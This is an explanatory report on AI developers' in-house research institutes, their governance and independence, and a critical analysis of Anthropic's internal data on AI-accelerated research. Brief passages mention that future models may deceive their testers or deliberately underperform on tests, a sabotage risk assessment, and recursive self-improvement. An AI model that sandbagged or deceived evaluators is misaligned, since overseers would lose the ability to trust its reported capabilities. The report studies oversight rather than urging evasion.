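# AI companies' own research institutes and their published risk warnings: role, independence and credibility

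## What company research bodies do and why their word is hard to judge

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Besides the engineers who build the models, these companies employ economists, social scientists and people who test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. A company research body is an institute, team or unit that does this kind of work, either inside a frontier developer or outside it with the developer's funding and direction. Companies and their research bodies publish some of this work as risk advisories, which warn or reassure outsiders about a danger or large effect of AI.

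What counts as "frontier" AI is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's 2025 law SB 53 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

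### Why AI companies hire economists and testers

Companies test their models for dangers partly because the law requires it. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The developer must publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a new model, and must regularly send the state a confidential summary about models it uses in-house. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework relating its safety practices to this law and to the European Union's code of practice. The law can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules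 for testing models and guarding against what the tests find, to September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53.

SB 53 imposes no such duty about jobs, so the companies employ economists by choice. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that Google had hired Alexander Imas, and Anthropic had hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, all professors who study AI and work. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation on AI and workers, told Tiku that lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on jobs, so they have reason to listen to whoever supplies it. Hiring professors also gives the companies some of the authority of outside experts. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, described a more internal purpose in The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He wants the company to understand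 the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its own decisions.

### Who holds the evidence

When Anthropic brought its economists, social scientists and testers of dangerous capabilities together in the Anthropic Institute, it said the new body had access to information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". The claim is fair, because a frontier developer has logs of how people use its products, models it has not released and records of what has gone wrong. Outsiders see only what the company shows them and what they can learn by using the product.

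Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have good access to information about themselves but a conflict of interest in reporting it, while outside assessors may have no conflict but often lack the access to judge the risk. They expect private information to matter more over time because developers withhold details that would help criminals and may use some dangerous systems only in-house. Future models may also deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about technology companies generally, saying that the industry produces and controls the data regulators would need to restrain it. They compare this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

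AI companies' internal data also has limits. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that usage data won't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, but watching the employer redesign its workflow would. The AI companies' customers therefore have some of the best evidence on jobs, and the common view that developers see everything is somewhat exaggerated. That view is much more accurate for unreleased models and security incidents.

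### Seven kinds of document

The documents a company publishes differ a good deal in what they are based on and who is responsible for them, but journalists tend to call them all "research".

A research paper has named authors and a method. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and two colleagues, including McCrory, studied their own employer (2026). They found that by August its AI agents were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour its employees worked, while junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Usage statistics come out in series, usually under a team's name. For "Cadences", an edition of the Anthropic Economic Index listed on Anthropic's *Research* page, the team sampled use of the Claude chatbot hour by hour.

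Forecasts and essays rest much more on judgement. *Economics*, the page of Anthropic's economists, links to a set of "Scenarios for our economic future". *Machines of Loving Grace* is an essay about what powerful AI could do for the world, which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote under his own name.

A safety assessment evaluates whether a particular model is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic published one on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company had concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it adopted a fixed procedure for its Risk Reports, which periodically assess the catastrophic risk from its own models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft the report and colleagues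 criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether to continue developing or releasing the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway.

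OpenAI's arrangement is broadly similar. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Threat notices tell the public about a misuse or weakness that the company has found, and they normally go out in the company's name. Anthropic issued one in November 2025 about a spying campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude. Policy proposals come from the people who deal with governments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) carries the label of the Global Affairs unit and no author's name. OpenAI also offered grants of up to $100,000 for research on related ideas. Anthropic keeps its Public Policy team separate from the Institute, but the Institute's Societal Impacts researchers work closely with policy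 staff.

The last kind is the investor disclosure. *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered Anthropic's stock market debut in November. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus. Its senior officers and most of its directors sign the filing, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

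Penalties are lighter outside securities law. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. As worded, this covers exaggerating the risk as well as understating it. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is not much of a deterrent for a company with revenue above $500 million. The ban doesn't cover misleading claims about jobs.

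### What independence consists of

Independence is the ability to choose questions, obtain data and publish results whether or not they suit the company. Nobody can measure that directly, but several parts of it leave evidence that outsiders can look for.

Funding is the easiest test of independence to check, but the least useful for comparing company research bodies, since they all fail it. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields an auditor's independence comes into doubt once a single client supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. A company research body gets its whole budget from the company it reports on. Checking funding is more useful when outsiders have taken a company's money. For example, OpenAI paid for the development of *FrontierMath*, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General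 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the mathematicians who contributed learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

A research body's independence also depends on who can appoint and dismiss its staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the company's Institute. Imas, Jones and Korinek are on leave from their universities, so each can presumably return to his post if he falls out with his employer, which gives him some independence. However, hiring can shape findings even if nobody puts pressure on the people hired. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for backing researchers whose views already suit the industry and then leaving them alone. All three economists had previously published work on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI. This doesn't discredit their work, but it means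 a company could get results it likes from them without changing a draft. At OpenAI, a further check is the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit foundation's board, which the OpenAI Foundation says governs safety practices across the whole company. The committee oversees the research but does not run it.

It is also hard to judge how a company research body chooses its questions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only 4 percent of papers from corporate AI laboratories dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed systems, such as persuasion, medical and financial use, or legal liability, compared with 6 percent of academic papers. That gap is too small for company ownership to be the main reason for the neglect. Mishkin criticizes AI companies more directly, saying they sometimes dwell on a future in which every worker is automated and look less closely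 at duller harms such as worse working conditions. Readers can count what a team has published, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page gives totals (51 posts from the alignment team, 26 from the economists), but they have no such record of the questions a team dropped.

A company's researchers need to see its data, and someone else needs to be able to check their work. Kinder credits Anthropic with sharing its figures on Claude's use openly, but no outsider could repeat the study of Anthropic's own workforce without the company's internal records.

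Publication control is the power to approve, delay, edit or stop a publication, and it probably matters most. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told Tiku that he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers in the industry had forbidden publication. He would not name the firms, so nobody can check his account. The danger is selective publication, in which a company misrepresents what its researchers found by releasing some results and withholding others, even if every released paper is sound. One remedy is external review, in which people not employed by the company examine its claims, with or without access to confidential evidence. Since April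 2026, Anthropic's Trust has been able to request such a review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

Staff who disagree with their company need protection, and SB 53 provides some. Frontier developers may not punish "covered employees" for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. These provisions would do little for an economist whose employer shelves a pessimistic paper on jobs, and they do not protect anyone for going to a newspaper. Anthropic has its own policy against retaliation, which also lets employees ask informally whether something breaks the company's scaling rules.

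A research body could fail on every one of these points and still be right. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists made remarkably accurate predictions of global warming, but the company they depended on did not disclose them, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall. Outsiders can be independent and still be wrong because they lack access. When a research body is not independent, readers cannot be sure that it would also have published unwelcome results. There is also some evidence that a lack of independence affects the numbers a developer reports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in which third parties often measured substantially lower benchmark scores than the developers had reported.

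### Reasons to play danger down, and to play it up

People often suspect companies of hiding harm, because customers may not buy a product that frightens them and a written admission of danger is useful to anyone who later sues. Brundage and colleagues add that release deadlines can push safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. On jobs, eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays claims by anonymous insiders and experts that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing on economic harm and preferred favorable findings, such as one that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

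AI companies also have an incentive to overstate risks, which is much less common in other industries. A tobacco company gained nothing by overstating the risk of cancer. But an AI company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising the capability that customers and investors want. Such warnings can also attract staff who hope to work where the stakes are highest. Anthropic has used public fear of AI in its advertising. Tiku describes a commercial that opens on a burning house while people ask whether they can trust AI.

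Alarm may also bring rules that hurt competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and the charge has since grown into a long public quarrel over motives. How plausible the charge is depends on the rule. SB 53 puts its main burdens on developers with large revenues, not on their small rivals. Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would fit the charge better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both mainly sell access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were on the same side of that issue. Their worries about open models may still be correct.

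Readers normally treat a statement that harms its author's interests as more likely to be sincere. These crossed incentives make that test hard to apply, because it is often unclear how much a warning harms an AI company. Wilmers and colleagues reported relatively fewer junior technical posts at Anthropic, which sounds like an admission. But they also reported more code per person and more sales per representative as the company's own agents spread, and those findings could help Anthropic sell its products.

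The researchers' motives differ from the company's. Some act on conviction even when it means giving up their jobs. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned and published a letter that ABC15 quotes as saying "The world is in peril". His departure is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, since people who already fear AI are more likely to take such jobs. Concern for their reputation encourages researchers to do honest work, at least if they expect to return to a university. The prospect of a job can have the opposite effect, even on people who have never worked for these companies. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic, and he thinks this narrows what academics study and recommend.

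Many experts on frontier AI also own stock in the companies, so many that Brundage and colleagues doubt there would be enough qualified auditors if all of them had to stand aside. They would bar only lead auditors from holding stock in the company under audit and have the rest of the team disclose theirs. Former employees may also find it hard to sell their shares at short notice while a company is private, so a researcher who resigns in protest can still own part of the company they are criticising.

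## The Anthropic Institute and its counterparts

Anthropic announced its Institute on 11 March 2026 and formed it from three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Institute started with about 30 people, according to Field's report for The Verge, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. Jack Clark, who runs the Institute as Head of Public Benefit, told Field that he expected the staff to double every year.

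Anthropic's announcement named three founding hires. Matt Botvinick, a fellow at Yale Law School and previously a senior director of research at Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to study how highly advanced AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and Field reports that she left after OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her job at Anthropic is to connect the economists' work to model training. If the advertisements were her reason for leaving, she is probably less likely than most to stay silent about a finding that is awkward for Anthropic.

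In the same announcement, Anthropic expanded its Public Policy team, which deals with governments on issues such as export controls and AI infrastructure. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over the team, and the company said it would open a Washington office that spring. Clark had run the policy team for more than five years, so research and lobbying are more closely linked than an organisation chart would show, although it makes sense to keep them apart.

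The launch also came days after Anthropic sued the US government for labelling it a supply-chain risk, a designation that would bar its customers from using its technology in Department of Defense work. Clark told Field that he had been considering such a role since November and that the dispute hadn't directly changed the research plans.

### The agenda and its promises

The agenda that Anthropic (2026) published on 7 May has four areas. "Economic diffusion" is about who adopts AI and who gains from it. One of its questions is how professions will produce experts if AI takes over the junior work that now trains people. Under "Threats and resilience", the Institute plans to study whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether it makes surveillance cheaper. "AI systems in the wild" covers what happens to people's beliefs when much of a population consults the same few models,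 and how existing law might apply to AI agents that act on their own. The last area, "AI-driven R&D", deals with AI that speeds up AI research. Its questions include how to measure the speed-up, who should have the power to slow it, and how company leaders and governments could rehearse for a sudden acceleration.

Some of these questions are awkward for a company that sells AI. For example, the Institute wants to know whether AI companies and governments could deliberately slow the spread of AI in a particular sector, much as central banks restrain inflation. Doing so would presumably reduce Anthropic's sales.

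In March, Field reported that the Institute planned to study people's emotional dependence on AI. The Institute's agenda, published two months later, doesn't mention emotional dependence by name. The closest item is a broad question about how to monitor changes in human behaviour. Anthropic calls the agenda a living document, so I would not read much into one missing phrase.

In the agenda, Anthropic promised to release more detailed data from its Economic Index, and to do so more often. It also promised to publish research on where society most needs to invest in resilience against new security risks from AI. Its third promise was to give more detail on how AI tools had sped up its own work, along with ideas about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor without human direction. Separately, the agenda describes a survey that will provide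 "monthly signals" of how people see AI affecting their work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described this as a promise of monthly reports on how AI is reshaping work, which is somewhat more than Anthropic had committed to.

By December 2026 Anthropic had clearly kept the promise about its own work. It published "When AI builds itself" in June, and later the study of its workforce by Wilmers and colleagues. The "Cadences" edition of the Economic Index, with its hour-by-hour samples, provides the kind of detailed data the agenda describes. The resilience promise is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, but finding flaws is different from working out which parts of society most need protection.

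None of the three promises has a deadline or a quantity, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken one. They also commit the company to publishing certain kinds of information rather than everything its researchers find, so Anthropic could keep all three and still withhold a particular paper.

### Testing the Institute's independence

Anthropic pays for the Institute. Field asked Clark whether Anthropic was worried about spending more on long-term research when it was likely to lose income in the short term, and Clark said he had "no concerns" about research funding. His answer was about whether the money would last, not about interference. The Verge put the remark directly under its headline, and a reader could easily take it for an assurance of independence.

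His explanation was that "people tend to buy trust", and that Anthropic regards its safety research as a "profit center". This is a good reason to expect the budget to survive a bad year, but it is less reassuring for a researcher whose findings would make customers trust Anthropic less. The Institute has no fixed share of computing power either. Clark said the company reserves some computing for the main training of new models and allocates the rest week by week according to "what seems most important", though he didn't expect conflicts.

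Anthropic could in principle pay for such research through its Public Benefit Fund, a separate body to which it has committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps work such as safety research in-house because it has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. The same reasoning would apply to much of what the Institute does. The fund also wouldn't be very independent, since Anthropic owns it outright.

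Clark's position is unusual for the head of a research institute because he is a co-founder with a large stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. On Lichtenberg's figures, that is roughly 1.4 percent of the company, worth about $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the share sale, although each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The seven also jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A co-founder is harder to push aside than a hired research director, so Clark may be better able to defend his staff, but he also has far more to lose if their work damages the company.

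Neither the launch announcement nor the agenda mentions a charter, an outside board or a guarantee of publication, and neither says who can stop a paper. As an example of how the Institute might influence Anthropic, the agenda gives "the company sharing data with the world that it otherwise would not". This suggests that the Institute can argue for releasing data but the company decides. When Field asked what would happen if the researchers found something that made Anthropic look bad, Clark replied that the co-founders have "similar values" about disclosure. He added that he and Dario Amodei had recently agreed that transparency was important despite the bad publicity it might bring. Clark may well be right about his colleagues, but a rule would be a stronger safeguard than their good intentions, especially if the company's leaders change.

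The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 probably cover many of the Frontier Red Team, but not the Institute's economists.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body best placed to restrain Anthropic's management. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of serving named beneficiaries. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. They choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

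The Trust's main power comes from a special class of stock with no economic value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that this stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. In practice, that means four of seven, and the co-founders' voting company has the deciding say over the other three.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out on 7 October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive normally entitled to break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

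Critics have also questioned whether the Trust could survive a serious dispute with shareholders. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it. loops found no way in the company's certificate of incorporation to override the Trust without its consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

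The trustees' independence from the company is also open to question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). This need not have affected his work as a trustee, but a ban on owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can hope for a senior job at the company.

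The Trust is more closely connected to the Institute than to most of Anthropic. The company developed the research agenda with the Trust and expects the Institute's work to become an important source of information for the trustees. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in the summer, and Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research. If managers shelved a major paper on jobs, Bernanke would be more likely than most outsiders to notice.

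It is less clear what he could do about it. The trustees advise the company's leaders, and loops notes that they receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Nothing in these published accounts gives them the power to order a paper's release or protect its author from dismissal. The Trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report, but the Institute's founding documents contain no similar arrangement for its papers. The trustees' strongest option is to replace directors, which is a drastic response to one suppressed paper.

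OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that trustees would readily use such a power. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, but the episode still showed that a legal right to remove someone may be worth little when staff and investors oppose its use.

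Trustees might find it easier to complain in public, and they now have a regular place to do it. In October 2026 Anthropic issued its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first in what it says will be an annual series. The report measures the company against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The company's self-assessment is about twelve pages long, and the Trust's closing commentary is about two.

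Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", referring to the company's progress. But Anthropic also defines what counts as success. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) made a similar point about the company's share filing, which gives it wide leeway in measuring its own benefit to society. The Trust's commentary could therefore be the most valuable part of these reports for an outside reader, as long as the trustees write it and the company doesn't edit it. The trustees would find it much easier to mention unpublished research there than to fight over it in the boardroom.

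### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI employs its own economic researchers and a chief futurist, so they depend on the company in much the same way as the Institute's staff depend on Anthropic. The same is true of researchers at Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, and at Microsoft Research.

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns 26 percent of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. It runs a separate programme on jobs. These subjects overlap heavily with the Institute's agenda, but the Foundation funds outside organisations to do the work.

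| Body | Reporting line | Funding | Publication rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute | Inside Anthropic, under a co-founder | Anthropic | No guarantee of publication in its launch announcement or agenda |
| OpenAI's economic researchers | Inside OpenAI | OpenAI | In dispute: anonymous insiders allege reluctance to publish on economic harm |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Outside organisations, funded by the non-profit that controls OpenAI | The Foundation, which owns 26 percent of OpenAI | Depend on each grantee and the terms of its grant |

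The Foundation is still not fully independent of OpenAI. Its stake gains value when the company does well, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are partial exceptions. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

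OpenAI's overseers have clearer power on paper than Anthropic's to stop the release of a dangerous model. An agreement with California's attorney general allows OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on such questions. But the OpenAI committee's power covers models and safety procedures, so it would not obviously help an economist whose paper OpenAI refused to publish.

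An outside group with a Foundation grant is in a better position than that economist, because its researchers don't work for OpenAI, whose managers presumably can't stop them from publishing. But the group still has to ask OpenAI for any internal data it needs.

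## "When AI builds itself": a warning based on a company's internal data

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *When AI builds itself*, a warning that relies largely on records only Anthropic holds. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own AI, and that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement. They write that this has not happened and may never happen, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Seventeen people, including Anton Korinek, gave feedback on the draft, but the credits mention no outside check of the figures.

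Favaro and Clark begin with public evidence. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to half. The limit for Anthropic's best model rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours two years later. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results, AI systems went from about 20 percent to nearly 100 percent in fifteen months.

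Tests like these show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up a company's work on the next one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had also noted in March that most existing data comes from benchmarks and may not reflect what AI does in real research. The Institute's paper offers new internal data, which could fill that gap.

### Counting code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Favaro and Clark explain in a footnote that the count is probably too low, because Anthropic's tracking software misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other automatic tools produced. The company's leaders had publicly put the share at 90 percent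 or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code.

That difference had already caused confusion. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim, putting the average share of merged code closer to 50 percent. The company could get near 90 only by counting code such as single-use scripts. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't check its estimate either. But fourteen months after the prediction the official figure was still "more than 80 percent", which suggests that Redwood was right.

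Redwood argued more broadly that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster anyone is working. AI makes it very easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Suppose an engineer keeps writing 100 useful lines a day by hand and has an AI add 400 lines of little value. The AI's share is then 80 percent, but the engineer has gained almost nothing. Redwood guessed that even if AI really wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double. It asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure, with its definition, in a formal document such as a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Favaro and Clark supplied the figure and much of the definition, but in an essay, where Redwood would expect fewer safeguards against error.

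Their other code statistic, placed near the top of the paper, is that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. They add that Anthropic doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so staff have no direct reason to pad their code.

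The paper gives inconsistent baselines for this prominent number. Its introduction compares current output with 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who analysed the figure, reads it as an average per contributor compared with 2021 to 2024, and stresses that it does not describe the median contributor. Using 2024 or 2021 to 2024 makes little difference because output was flat over those years. Including 2025 would matter more, since by Kwa's account output had already reached 2.5 times the baseline by the end of that year. A few people running many agents could also raise the average well above the output of a typical engineer.

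Favaro and Clark report that human review of the extra code has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it can merge. When the company tried the reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Favaro and Clark offer only opinion on the quality of Claude's code. Many staff think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all staff agree.

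### What staff estimated and what Claude judged

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to estimate how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI. The median estimate of this factor, known as uplift, was about four. The question sensibly covered only projects that people would have been working on anyway, which excluded work they took on just because AI had made it easy.

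Favaro and Clark expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower", but gave no corrected number. They noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and that METR had earlier found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. In that 2025 trial, as Kwa describes it, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that result, so Anthropic's staff probably overestimated the uplift by less. METR (2026) had also criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys, partly for its small sample.

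Respondents also had to imagine doing their jobs without AI, and some hadn't worked that way for a while. One employee Favaro and Clark quote had not personally written any code for about five months. I would treat the answer of four as good evidence that staff find the tools very useful, but weak evidence that the factor is four rather than two.

Anthropic also measures how often its staff's Claude Code sessions succeed. A separate Claude model reads the record of each session and counts it as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer does not know in advance what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible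 and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

Favaro and Clark warn that the success rate can fluctuate in the short term as staff bring different kinds of work. They don't report how often human reviewers agreed with the Claude judge, which may well miss the same errors as the Claude agent. Engineers who no longer read the code closely will also correct it less often, so a session can count as a success because nobody noticed the mistake. People also learn over time which problems Claude handles well. These factors could account for some of the rise from 26 to 76 percent, but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

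### Tests with a fixed goal

The code-speed test has a more objective score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

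Favaro and Clark explain in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold figure doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. They suggest comparing models with each other and with the human result, which is reasonable because every model faces the same task. However, they don't say how long Claude worked or what its attempts cost.

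In a more ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

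The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A numerical score also lets agents try many ideas and keep whichever works best. Much research has no such score, and someone has to decide which question is worth asking and whether a surprising result is real.

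### The next-step test

Favaro and Clark concede that Claude is still much weaker at this kind of judgement. Their main evidence that it is improving comes from a test of whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation better than an Anthropic researcher.

"When AI builds itself" reports a test based on real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. The test used one moment from each session, 129 in total, when the researcher took a wrong turn before the work got back on track. Various Claude models saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step.

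The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was 64 percent. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, especially because the question in the chart's heading is whether the model can "pick a better next step than the human".

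But the test included only moments when the human had chosen badly. In chess, too, many weaker players could improve on a stronger player's blunders. Favaro and Clark acknowledge in the main text that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, but they put the result that shows how much this matters in a footnote. When they ran the same test at 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

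A reader needs both figures to estimate how often the model would win overall. If researchers chose badly at one moment in four and well at the other three, and the two rates held across all such moments, the judge would prefer the model 0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 20 = 31 percent of the time. The model would win half the time only if researchers chose badly at about 68 percent of moments. This estimate is rough, because many real decisions are neither clearly bad nor clearly good, and the footnote gives one approximate rate for "the models" without a separate figure for Mythos Preview. Still, it's hard to find a plausible mix of good and bad decisions in which Claude comes out ahead.

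The judge could also see how the human's choice had turned out, but it had to predict how the model's alternative would have gone because nobody had tried it. This probably helped the model at the 129 bad moments, where the human's detour had failed, and hurt it at the 127 good ones, so the true gap between the two rates may be smaller than it looks.

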